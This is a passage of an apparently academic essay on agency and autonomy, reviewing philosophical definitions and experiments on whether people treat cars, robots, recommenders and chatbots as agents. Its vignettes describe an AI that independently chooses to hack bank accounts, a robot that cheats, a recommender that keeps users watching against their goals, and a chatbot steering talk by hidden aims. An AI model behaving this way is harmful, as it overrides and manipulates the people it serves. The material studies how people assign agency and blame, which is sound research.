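Cummins's thesis is more plausible if taking a thing's side only means judging events by how they affect its aims. It cannot mean wishing the thing well, because a chess player predicts her opponent's moves from the opponent's goals while hoping to win, and a doctor who understands what is good for a bacterium may prescribe an antibiotic.

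That leaves the question of why people take a bacterium's side but not a flame's, when oxygen could equally be called good for the flame. If people merely happen not to take the flame's side, someone who did would not be mistaken. To avoid this result, Cummins says that the values an observer recognises must have a basis in the system's identity as a self-sustaining thing, but on his account a flame has such an identity too. A better explanation is that the bacterium changes what it does to get what it needs, while the flame burns whatever it reaches, and this difference would exist even if nobody took either side.

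Self-governance, unlike the other two kinds of autonomy, implies agency, because anyone who acts on aims of her own is an agent. But other people may not treat her as one. For example, doctors have sometimes believed that patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, were unconscious.

### What these systems lack

None of these machines has a face, but that cannot be the whole reason people do not treat them as agents, because people saw Heider and Simmel's triangles as agents, and those had no faces either. The talking lift suggests that a human voice can make people more likely to treat a machine as an agent. People also tend to credit unpredictable gadgets with more of a mind, but unpredictability does not seem to be enough. A defibrillator can deliver an unexpected shock and tornadoes are hard to predict, yet people do not usually treat either as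 an agent.

A visible goal may matter more than autonomy in whether people treat a system as an agent. Relays and pacemakers work out of sight. A lift moves towards an obvious destination, but the passenger chose it, so observers can explain the journey by what the passenger wants.

Many of these systems also have no body of their own for people to notice. A pacemaker is inside a patient's body, and the grid's protection consists of many devices with different owners. But corporations have no single body either, and Ladak's participants attributed much more agency to them than to any of the AI systems. Unlike relays, corporations have people who can speak for them, answer accusations and pay fines. Nobody can get an explanation or an apology from a relay, so it makes more sense to blame its owner.

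Dennett's theory explains better than any missing cue why people do not treat the simplest machines as agents. Someone who knows that a pacemaker waits one second and then sends a pulse can predict what it will do without ascribing beliefs to it, and when a relay does something surprising, an engineer can check its settings. This explanation does not work for AlphaFold, because nobody can follow its calculations in detail. But people can still take the design stance towards it, and expect it to predict a protein's shape well because its makers built it to do so.

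### Recommender systems as agents that people miss

People may also fail to treat something as an agent because they haven't noticed what it is doing. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* gives the example of a neural network that chooses which videos to show each user of a site such as YouTube. Its developers train it to maximise the time people spend watching.

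Crook rates this system on eight features that various disciplines associate with agency. It scores highly on pursuing a goal, because training directs everything it does towards one objective, and fairly well on learning and flexibility. It scores very poorly on having a body and on reflecting on its goals. Crook gives it only a low to moderate score for autonomy, because it acts only when a user prompts it. It has much more autonomy in the operational sense, because it selects videos without supervision.

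People recognise agents by features such as a body and self-propelled movement, but other features can also make an agent hard to deal with. A runner who meets a growling dog sees at once that it may not want her to pass, and changes her route. A video recommender has no body and never moves, but it learns what holds a viewer's attention and adapts to her. Nothing warns her to be on her guard, and she may watch until two in the morning although she meant to get more sleep.

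Crook sets four conditions for explaining harm in this way. The user must suffer harm from acting against her considered goals. The system must behave as if it were maximising something that depends on her acting against those goals. The harm must depend on the system's agent-like abilities and also on her failure to recognise the system as an agent. Many users report spending more time on such platforms than they would like, which is some evidence of harm. Crook also cites a study by Hasan and colleagues, which found that recommender systems contribute to excessive use of video sites. The only evidence for the last condition comes from experiments in which people reacted differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, and Crook calls this evidence "merely suggestive".

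The second condition is also doubtful. A recommender that maximises viewing time gains just as much from a viewer who planned to spend the evening watching films as from one who meant to go to bed. It works against a user's goals only when she would rather be doing something else. Some users already complain that "the algorithm" wants to keep them watching. Crook would probably reply that these users have only inferred this, whereas he is concerned with the automatic recognition people experience when they see a dog.

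Crook does not try to settle whether a recommender is an agent, but the example supports a strong argument against the simplest relational definition, which says that being an agent consists in being treated as one. Under that definition, people could never all overlook an agent. Yet it makes sense to say that viewers overlooked something that was pursuing a goal to their detriment before anyone noticed. Being an agent therefore seems to involve more than being treated as one. The argument requires only that people could miss an agent, so it does not depend on Crook's evidence about harm.

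Nobody at the company chose the video that this viewer saw at midnight, and the company's wish to sell advertising does not predict which one it was. One also has to know what the system has learned about the viewer, whereas with the bomb-disposal robot the soldier's aims explained each movement. This counts against the objection that the agent the viewers have missed is the company. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* takes that view of algorithms in general, holding that whatever they do comes ultimately from the people who supply their objectives and data.

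### A better-informed observer

A defender of a relational definition can reply that a thing is an agent if a well-informed observer *would* treat it as one, even if nobody does. A viewer who learned how the developers had trained the recommender could predict it quite well by supposing that it wants to keep her watching and believes she likes videos about plane crashes. She would expect another plane crash after finishing one, and something different if she kept skipping them. She would not need to know how the network calculates its recommendations. On this version of the definition, the recommender may well be an agent, and its users can be wrong about whether it is one.

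Under this reply, how people actually treat a system no longer determines whether it is an agent. If every viewer regarded the recommender as a mere list of videos, they would be badly informed, and the recommender could still be an agent. A community also could not make something an agent just by agreeing to treat it as one.

The reply must also assume an observer who knows what the system tends to achieve but cannot work through how it does so. Learning the recommender's goal gives a viewer a reason to take the intentional stance towards it, but a patient who learns the one-second rule has a reason to stop taking that stance towards her pacemaker. An observer who could calculate every step inside the recommender, like Dennett's Martians, would not need the stance for the recommender either. Dennett can add that the pattern in the recommender's choices is real whether or not any observer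 needs it, but then the recommender is an agent mostly because of facts about the recommender itself.

The same reply makes it uncertain again whether the unattended machines are agents. A grid's protection system, like the reactor's control system, might be an agent that everyone has mistaken for equipment. The basic pacemaker is a safer example of autonomy without agency, because people can already predict its pulses from its timing rule.

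## Experiments on whether more autonomy makes people see an agent

Autonomy could make a system more likely to seem like an agent even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer although some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Single cases such as the steered robot and the lift can't show whether autonomy has this effect. To test this, researchers have to vary how much a system does unaided while keeping everything else the same, or keep its autonomy fixed and vary something else.

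### A car called Iris

For *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter told them what it was about to do. The third group had the same self-driving car, but the experimenters called it Iris, referred to it as female and replaced the experimenter's explanations with recordings of a human voice.

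After a six-minute drive, participants rated from 0 to 10 how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. The average was 2.6 for the ordinary car, 5.9 for the self-driving car and 7.3 for Iris. Psychologists often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Self-driving raised the ratings by a *d* of 1.44, and the name, gender and voice added a further 0.65.

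The questions probably exaggerate the effect of autonomy. A car that steers itself has to detect what is around it, so someone could give it a higher score just by describing its equipment correctly. This is less likely to explain why Iris scored higher than the nameless car, because both had the same equipment. The experiment also had no ordinary car with a name and a voice, so it can't show how much those features would raise the score without self-driving.

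During a second drive, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. All but one participant crashed, and the other driver was clearly at fault. Participants still blamed the self-driving car much more than the ordinary one (*d* = 1.29), though they blamed Iris somewhat less than the nameless self-driving car. Waytz and colleagues thought the comparison with the ordinary car "not particularly interesting", since people can't hold an object responsible if it has no agency. But that comparison is the one that bears on autonomy. The blame score combined blame for the car, its engineers and its manufacturer, so participants may have been blaming people more than the machine.

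The effect of human features may not be robust either. Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues showed people animations of an accident involving a self-driving car, and varied whether a humanoid robot was present and how it conversed. After testing 147 of a planned 300 participants, they had found no direct effect on trust and only a possible effect on blame.

### A robot that cheats

*No Fair!!* (Short et al., 2010) varied a robot's behaviour instead of its autonomy. Sixty people played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot played fairly with some of them, but with others it sometimes announced that it had won a round it had lost, or changed its hand after seeing the person's. Participants engaged with the robot more socially and attributed more mental states to it when it cheated. They tended to take the false announcements for a malfunction, but a change of hand looked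 deliberate to them.

A robot that changes its hand also moves more, and movement is itself a cue to agency. Litoiu and colleagues (2015) ruled out the extra movement as the explanation in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*. Their robot changed its hand with all 83 participants, to win with some and to lose or draw with others. People were more likely to report the change, and far more likely to protest, when it turned the robot's loss into a win.

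The robot was no more autonomous when it cheated to win than when it cheated to lose, so autonomy can't explain the difference. The two cases differed in whether the robot's move went against the player's interests. Protesting is also a fairly direct sign of treating something as an agent, since people rarely complain to a machine about unfairness unless they hold it responsible, at least for a moment.

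### Who decided to rob the bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* comes closer to varying autonomy directly. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the low-autonomy story, a user called Henry Brown tells the AI to hack the accounts for money. In the medium-autonomy story, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses hacking. In the high-autonomy story, he only mentions his political ambitions, and the AI decides to seek money and chooses how to get it. The table shows participants' ratings of the AI and Henry on separate scales from 0 to 100.

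| What the AI chose | AI as cause | Henry as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Means only | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants saw the AI as more of a cause when it chose the means than when it followed an order (*d* = 0.66), and they blamed it more (*d* = 0.86). They thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the AI in both stories, so they did not see it as more necessary to the outcome. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, although that brings it closest to acting on its own aims.

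The stories vary who makes the decisions, not how long the AI works without a person. In both the low and high stories, the AI finds the security flaws, gets past the bank's protections and transfers the money without help, so this is not quite a test of operational autonomy.

The stories also differ in ways other than autonomy. The low-autonomy story calls Henry "a malicious user" and has him order a crime, which gives participants a reason to blame him. The medium-autonomy story describes the AI as having taken "the initiative" and decided "autonomously". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) found that such wording can by itself affect how people assign responsibility, among those with less experience of AI.

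The researchers use "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, so they label the three stories low, medium and high "AI agency". The experiment shows only that people blame an AI more when it makes more of the decisions, but a reader could easily conclude from the labels that people blame it more when they see it as more of an agent. Researchers would have to measure separately whether people also see an AI as more of an agent when it makes more of the decisions.

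The ratings give some indirect evidence of whether people saw the AI as an agent. The causality ratings are the weakest evidence, because people say that a storm caused a flood without treating the storm as an agent. The blame ratings are better, since blaming something is one way of holding it answerable. Participants also rated how far the AI could have foreseen the losses, and saying that it could have foreseen them comes close to crediting it with beliefs. This rating rose from 52 to 69 when the AI chose the means, but the difference was no longer significant in a later experiment that added the AI's developer to the story.

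Blame can also depend on closeness to the harm. Another version of the experiment divided the AI into a language model that worked out the steps and a tool that carried them out. When Henry had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool (79) more than the model (70). The model was directing the tool step by step, so it should have received more blame if blame simply followed autonomy.

The researchers also swapped the roles, so that the AI ordered Henry to hack the accounts. Participants rated Henry's blame at 87 when he obeyed, and the AI's at 47 when it obeyed the same order from him. They may have assumed that a person can refuse an order and an AI can't. If so, their judgements depended on how much autonomy they already believed humans and machines have, as well as on the stories.

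### A month with a chatbot

These experiments lasted minutes, and the bank stories involved no contact with an AI. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) asked 22 adults to chat for a month with Day, a chatbot companion the researchers had built. The participants talked to it for about 75 hours in total, or nearly three and a half hours each. They did not know at first that Day had a goal for each conversation. One of them said afterwards, "It has a mind of its own."

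Participants noticed this most when Day went against the direction they wanted to take. If it kept returning to a subject and asked how something had made them feel, they saw more intention in it and sometimes felt pushed. If it said it was bored and wanted to change the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over. Yet Day had little autonomy in the operational sense. It could start a conversation, but the conversation continued only if the participant joined in, and the participant could leave at any time.

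At the end of the month, the researchers revealed Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of its users. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted, as if they had noticed a puppet's strings. Under Dennett's theory, they had no reason to be disappointed, because knowing what Day is trying to do should make it easier to predict. The disenchanted participants seem to have cared whose goals Day was pursuing. That concern is about self-governance, and it would remain even if Day could run for longer without a person.

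The study had no comparison group that talked to a chatbot without goals, so it can't show how much Day's strategies contributed. Interviews about control may also encourage people to describe a conversation as a struggle for it. The study is good evidence that a chatbot with little autonomy can seem to have a mind of its own, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

People who use the same system can also disagree about whether it is an agent. In an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff (2024), participants used ChatGPT and then filled in a questionnaire. Some saw it as an agent and others did not, according to Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency*. A difference in autonomy is unlikely to explain this, since ChatGPT did not run unaided for longer with one user than with another. The users may have had different conversations, or they may have noticed the same things and disagreed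 about what it takes to be an agent.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and words

Researchers usually find out whether people see a system as an agent by asking them, but people's answers do not always match their reactions. In the driving simulator, Waytz and colleagues measured trust both with a questionnaire and by participants' reactions to the crash. They recorded the change in each person's heart rate, and 42 students watched videos and rated how startled the participants looked.

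People in the nameless self-driving car reported much more trust than those in the ordinary car (*d* = 0.98), but they were no calmer in the crash. People in Iris were calmer than those in the nameless car (*d* = 0.68), but did not report significantly more trust. A researcher using only the questionnaire would conclude that autonomy mattered and the name and voice hardly did, while one using only the physical reactions would conclude the opposite. Neither measures perceived agency directly; people can be calm in a lift, for example, without thinking it has goals.

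People can also hold a system partly responsible while describing it as a mere tool. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* covers a study by Longin, Bahrami and Deroy that compared warning systems in cars. Participants assigned some responsibility to a system that used AI, alongside the human driver, but not to a conventional one. Both systems only gave warnings, and participants described both as mere tools. The word "AI" therefore increased the responsibility people assigned to the system without any increase in its autonomy.

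Jung and Glawatzki found a similar mismatch among students of communication science and computer science who used ChatGPT. According to the University of Münster's *Qualitative Study on Usage Practices of ChatGPT published*, most students called it a tool or an assistant, but the way they used it suggested that they also treated it as a partner without realising it. Their behaviour is not firm evidence of what they thought, because someone who types "please" to a chatbot may be treating it as a partner or may just be typing out of habit.

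People can rank systems differently on two sets of questions, even within one survey. Ladak and colleagues found that, of the AI systems in their survey, people rated Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, highest for planning and self-control, but held the Tesla most responsible. Whether people see Cicero or the Tesla as "more of an agent" therefore depends on which set of questions is used.

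Indirect measures don't rely on self-reports, but they can be hard to interpret. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, people working beside a virtual partner said they felt less in control than when they worked alone. But they also perceived the time between their action and its result as shorter, which psychologists usually take as a sign of a stronger sense of control. The experiment concerned people's sense of their own agency, but self-reports and indirect measures could also disagree when people attribute agency to machines.

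Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed people short picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Participants moved a slider between a mechanical description of what iCub was doing and one that mentioned what it wanted or believed. On average they leaned slightly towards the mechanical description. This method measures explanation by goals, and so Dennett's stance, much more directly than asking how smart a car is, though people may choose the explanation that sounds more sensible instead of the one they would use in daily life.

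Some of these conflicts arise because the measures capture different ways of treating a system as an agent, and autonomy could affect one without affecting the others. A conflict is more troubling when two measures are meant to capture the same thing, as with trust in the driving simulator. Anicker is leading a project that runs until 2028 and, according to DIID's *Large Language Models as communicative actors*, will develop indicators of implicit and explicit attributions of agency to language models.

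### What autonomy adds

Autonomy seems to matter most when a system takes over something a person would otherwise have done or decided. While someone is steering a car, her aims explain where it goes, just as a soldier's aims explain the path of his robot. Once the car steers itself, her aims still explain its destination but not why it just slowed down. Similarly, Henry's wish for money doesn't explain why the AI robbed a bank when it could have tried to earn the money legally. To explain that, participants had to refer to the AI's own choice.

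This would also explain why there was no further increase when the AI chose its goal. The AI's choice to hack was already needed to explain the crime, so letting it also choose to seek money did little to shift the explanation from Henry to the AI. When the researchers added a developer who had failed to test the system, participants rated Henry lower but the AI about the same. That also fits, because the developer's negligence explains why the AI was able to rob the bank but not why it did so.

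Other cues can make a system seem more like an agent without any change in its autonomy. Cheating at a game and changing the subject of a conversation both suggest that the system has an aim that conflicts with the person's, so it is hard to explain the system's behavior by what the person wants. A name and a voice must work in some other way, since the car named Iris drove exactly as the nameless one did.

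None of these experiments varied how long a system worked without a person, so they are weak evidence about AI agents that run for hours. If autonomy matters mainly because it stops people from explaining a system's behavior in terms of someone else's aims, running time alone should add little. An AI that follows a fixed list of instructions for ten hours should seem no more like an agent than one that does so for ten minutes. An AI that finds its own way around an obstacle in its first ten minutes should seem more like an agent than either. Researchers could test this by independently varying task length and the AI's freedom to choose its methods, then asking people to explain what the AI did and say whom they blame.

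## Definitions that place agency in the system, and what they leave to the observer

If being an agent depends only on facts about the system, people who blame a robot or coax a machine can be wrong about whether it is an agent. Anyone who holds this view has to specify which facts matter without appealing to how people react. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions, which differ on how autonomous an agent must be. Critics reply that an observer has to make choices before using any of these definitions to decide whether a system is an agent.

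### The bacterium, the kitten and the tremor

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the most carefully worked-out answer in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start with a description they expect to be uncontroversial, that an agent is a system doing something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They draw three conditions from it and hold that anything that meets all three is an agent.

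The first is *individuality*. An observer can treat a table, a lamp, a pen and a computer as one system, a workplace, but nothing in these objects separates them from the rest of the office. A living cell separates itself from its surroundings by rebuilding its own membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must be an individual in the way a cell is. If a system were an individual only because an observer had drawn a line around it, that observer would need another observer to draw a line around her, and so on forever, unless some systems are individuals without an observer. This argument counts against the claim that every boundary depends on an observer. It does not show that every agent must make its own boundary, because the regress would also stop if only observers made theirs.

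The second condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the agent must be the source of the interaction. "Source" is hard to define. It can't mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is still doing something even though most of the energy comes from the wind. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either, because someone diving off a cliff moves much like someone who has fallen off it, apart from a split second at the start.

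Barandiaran and colleagues suggest instead that an agent *modulates* the interaction, which they express in three equations. In simplified form, these are:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, so the equations treat the two alike. In the third, the agent's state changes *p*, a condition that affects how the agent and environment interact, such as whether the diver's feet are on solid ground. The diver is the source of the dive because her muscles change *p* when she jumps, even though gravity causes most of the fall.

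The third condition is *normativity*. An agent must act according to a standard that it can meet or miss. A bacterium searching for food can fail to find it, for example, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of motion. The standard must also be the agent's own, not one that a designer or observer applies to it. A cell's standard comes from what it needs to survive.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

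| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

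These verdicts apply only to particular interactions. The kitten isn't an agent when its mother moves it closer to keep it warm, but it would be one if it crawled to her. The person with the tremor is an agent in almost everything else she does.

The paper then describes a kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible, so any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. This property, called organisational closure, is supposed to settle where the system's boundary lies. For example, a plant depends on sunlight but does nothing to keep the sun going, so the sun is not part of the plant. A system with organisational closure is an agent in an interaction if it changes the terms of that interaction in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes.

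Organisational closure is therefore necessary for agency on this definition but not sufficient, since the cell has it even while water is only seeping through its membrane. How long a system can run without an operator doesn't matter. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed, which would exclude many robots. But they don't restrict agency to living things. The processes that sustain one another could be habits or patterns of brain activity, so a machine might qualify if its habits kept each other going.

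### A bird that learns to eat red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an agent's behaviour is an action only if a thought controls it, and does so because of what the thought means. He contrasted this with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and they taste good, so it learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. It learns this partly because the state occurs when pellets are there. From then on, the state causes pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske was willing to say that the bird *thinks* there is a red pellet in front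 of it.

A thermostat also has an inner state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, changes flower colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season. Neither is an agent on Dretske's account, because neither learned its response. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could have set up the same connection. Butlin rightly finds it unsatisfying to reply that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, because this assumes the verdict the theory is supposed to justify. He thinks it may help to add that an agent should have some independence from the information its makers gave it.

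Butlin also thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. After each image, training adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely next time. This produced a pattern of internal activity that tends to occur when the network is shown a panda and causes it to answer "panda". The pattern came to cause that answer because it tends to occur with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

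What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is *instrumental* behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it will make possible later. His example of a system that has it is a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Nobody told this program which move was correct. It saw only the screen and the score, and it estimated how much reward would eventually follow from each action *a* in each state *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). After every move it corrected the estimate by an amount that depended on

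*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, γ makes later rewards count for less, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that a move earns nothing at once and that the program values it at 2, but it leads to a state where the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the program raises its estimate of the move. In this way it learns to make moves that only pay off later. AlexNet can't learn anything similar, because its answer about one image has no effect on which image comes next.

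This is a plausible account of what it takes to have a goal, though part of Butlin's support for it is that it matches people's first impressions of which programs are agents. The theory doesn't require operational autonomy. A caged bird that depends on its keeper for everything can still learn to eat red pellets, and the Atari program can stop whenever a game ends.

Dretske's conditions don't mention an observer either, but an observer may still have to decide what the bird's inner state indicates. If the only small red things in its cage are pellets, the state correlates equally well with red pellets, small red things and food. Philosophers disagree about whether the bird's history of learning determines which of these the state indicates.

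### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Even a kitchen clock is autonomous in this sense, because its hands move without anyone touching them, but it isn't adaptable, because it can't change its own rules.

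A system meets these conditions only at a *level of abstraction*, the set of features that someone has chosen to observe. For example, if someone observes only a chess computer's moves, the computer never does anything without a stimulus, so it isn't autonomous. But if they also observe its memory, they may see the memory changing constantly while the computer waits for its opponent, as it works out replies to moves that the opponent hasn't yet made.

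The level can also affect whether a system is adaptable. Suppose a program learns noughts and crosses by adjusting a table of numbers after each game. Someone who sees only its moves notices that it used to lose to a certain opening and now doesn't, so its rules seem to have changed. A programmer who can see the table finds that one fixed rule has been updating the numbers all along.

Floridi and Sanders do not require an agent to have mental states or free will, and they allow that an organisation can be an agent. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that an octopus's tentacles also meet their three conditions. If a tentacle is not an agent, the conditions are too weak. But Floridi and Sanders could accept that a tentacle is an agent at a level of abstraction that covers a single tentacle, while the whole octopus is the agent at another level.

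Their definition combines the two approaches. Once someone has chosen a level of abstraction, only facts about the system determine whether it is an agent. But those facts can't determine the level, because it depends on how someone chooses to describe the system.

### Redrawing the boundary around the cats

Cummins argues that the definition in *Defining Agency* depends on a similar choice, although it is meant to avoid one. The kitten fails the second condition because its mother moves it. But if an observer treats the mother and her kittens as one system, the movement begins inside that system. It also serves the family's need to keep its young warm, so the family seems to meet all three conditions. Cummins concedes in a footnote that a cat family may be a poor example because it might not have organisational closure.

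It is unclear whether a mother cat and her kittens meet the test for closure, because the definition does not specify how much the parts of a network must depend on one another. The kittens live on their mother's milk, and their suckling keeps the milk flowing, so some of the family's processes sustain one another. But the mother could survive without the kittens, and within a few months they will be able to survive without her.

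Even if the family is an agent, the kitten still isn't one when its mother moves it. Both claims can be true because they are about different systems, just as a football team can score although its goalkeeper doesn't. Redrawing the boundary changes which system we are asking about, but it doesn't show that the answer for either system depends on the observer.

Cummins also disputes the boundary in the tremor case. He thinks it is wrong to attribute the tremor to the person or even to her body, because it arises in a part of the body that has gone from a steady state to an oscillating one. This seems right, but the tremor is not an action whether we attribute it to her or only to that part of her body.

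Another complaint is that the second condition is circular, because saying that a system "engages in" modulations already describes it as an agent. The wording does suggest this, but the equations don't depend on it. Saying that the Moon modulates the tides, for example, doesn't imply that the Moon is an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem. Their equations separate the conditions of an interaction from the quantities that vary within it, and they admit that this separation is often "a matter of choice for the modeler". In a model of the dive, contact with the ground could be a condition that the diver changes when she jumps. It could also be another quantity that varies along with her height and speed. The third equation then disappears, and the model again treats the diver and her surroundings alike.

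### Four choices in a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), working from reinforcement learning, extend the argument to every condition in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from the three conditions of *Defining Agency* and divide the third into having a goal and adapting to reach it. Deciding whether a system is an agent then requires choosing a boundary, a set of causal variables, a criterion for pursuing a goal, and a criterion for adapting. Abel and colleagues call these choices together a *reference frame* and claim that a system is or isn't an agent only relative to one.

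They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick could count as part of her if she uses it to feel her way, or as part of her surroundings if she is only carrying it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include an entire neural network and the random number generator it uses, or just the last few layers of the network. Important facts about the agent, such as which strategy is best for it, can depend on where the boundary is.

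To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. The wall's fall clearly started with the ball and its operator. But applying this distinction generally requires a model of which variables affect which, and two plausible choices of variables can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model contains an agent.

Goals are even easier to attribute to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's goal, so an observer needs some principle for excluding goals like these. One principle, from Dennett, is to ask whether it is useful to describe the system in terms of a goal.

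Abel and colleagues consider a program that always gives the same output for the same input. The program adapts whenever its input changes if any change in output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if only a change in how it responds to a given input counts.

These claims are not equally strong. The choice of boundary mostly determines which system one is asking about, as with the cats. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. But their example of adaptation seems to depend on the ambiguity of the word "adapt". The program responds to its input and doesn't change how it responds, and two people who use different criteria for adapting can agree on both facts. The claim about causal variables is more worrying, but some choices of variables are worse than others. For example, a model that left out the wrecking ball would make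 it look as though the wall had fallen by itself.

The claim about goals is the hardest to answer, because nothing in a rock's movement shows that it isn't trying to reach the bottom of the hill. But *Defining Agency* offers a principle for excluding this goal, which is that a system's goals must matter to its own continued existence. A rock lasts just as long at the top of the hill as at the bottom, and a thermostat is not harmed if the room gets cold, but a bacterium that finds no food will die. Abel and colleagues do not discuss this principle. They could object that preferring it to Dennett's is itself a choice. It is, but the choice is about what the word "goal" should mean. People make such choices about every word, and this doesn't make everything they describe relative to an observer.

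### Leaving out the physics

Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, gives the observer a larger role in determining the source of action. He proposes that an agent is any system with physical links that an account ignores. For example, a person can heat a gas by compressing it with a piston, and the wind can do the same by driving air down a mountainside. A physicist who cares only about the gas can ignore what made the person push or the wind blow, and Rovelli holds that this is what makes them agents in that account.

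People usually mean more than this by "agent", and Rovelli distinguishes several kinds. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an *external* agent in an account of the Moon's surface that leaves out where the meteorite came from. A computer that controls a door is an *internal* agent, with complex workings that we could reconstruct. A man deciding whether to open the door is an *independent* agent, because his workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. The difference between the man and the computer therefore depends on what the observer can reconstruct. Dennett's Martians, who could follow every particle in the man's body, would class him with the computer.

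Rovelli thinks agency is more than a matter of description, though. When an independent agent chooses among *N* alternatives, it produces log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of information, or three bits if there are eight alternatives. He argues that producing this information requires an increase in entropy, and that this is also why agents can affect the future but not the past. His model of a choice needs only a warm object that occasionally touches one of several colder ones. The warm object heats the one it touches, which then stays warmer than the others for a while.

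Even a hot stone could meet this condition, so it can't separate agents from everything else. Rovelli's proposal does explain why a soldier can be the agent in an account of how his robot moves, while a collection of nerves and muscles can be the agent in an account of how his hand moves. But it doesn't explain why anyone would hold the soldier responsible and not the wind.

### Do living things have purposes?

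The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela once held that goals exist only in an observer's description, which would mean that even a bacterium has no norms of its own. In a passage that Cummins quotes, they describe living things as machines that produce themselves, and say that purposes belong only to the way people talk about these machines. They conclude that living systems "are purposeless systems".

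Hans Jonas denied that an organism is a machine, because an animal's body uses food to build and replace its own parts, whereas an engine only burns its fuel. An organism exists only as long as it keeps doing this, so Jonas held that its goal is its own continued existence. *Defining Agency* takes its idea of organisational closure from Varela and relies on Jonas for the idea that such a system has norms, so their disagreement affects a central part of its definition.

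Cummins doubts that the two sides fundamentally disagree, partly because Varela later drew heavily on Jonas. He thinks these writers sometimes fail to separate how a system works from how it appears to an observer. But they do seem to disagree. Both sides can accept that a bacterium will die without food, whether or not anyone is watching. Jonas adds that the bacterium *ought* to find food, from its own point of view. His comparison with an engine shows that organisms depend on their own activity in an unusual way, but it doesn't follow that they aim at survival.

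A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet stinging is one of the clearest examples of a bee acting. If the bee's norms came only from what it needs to survive, the sting would be a failure, or not an action at all. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that come from other self-sustaining patterns, including social ones, so they could say that the sting serves the colony. But an observer would still have to choose whether to judge the bee by its own needs or the colony's, because the facts about what sustains each don't determine which standard to use.

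### Speed needs a frame too

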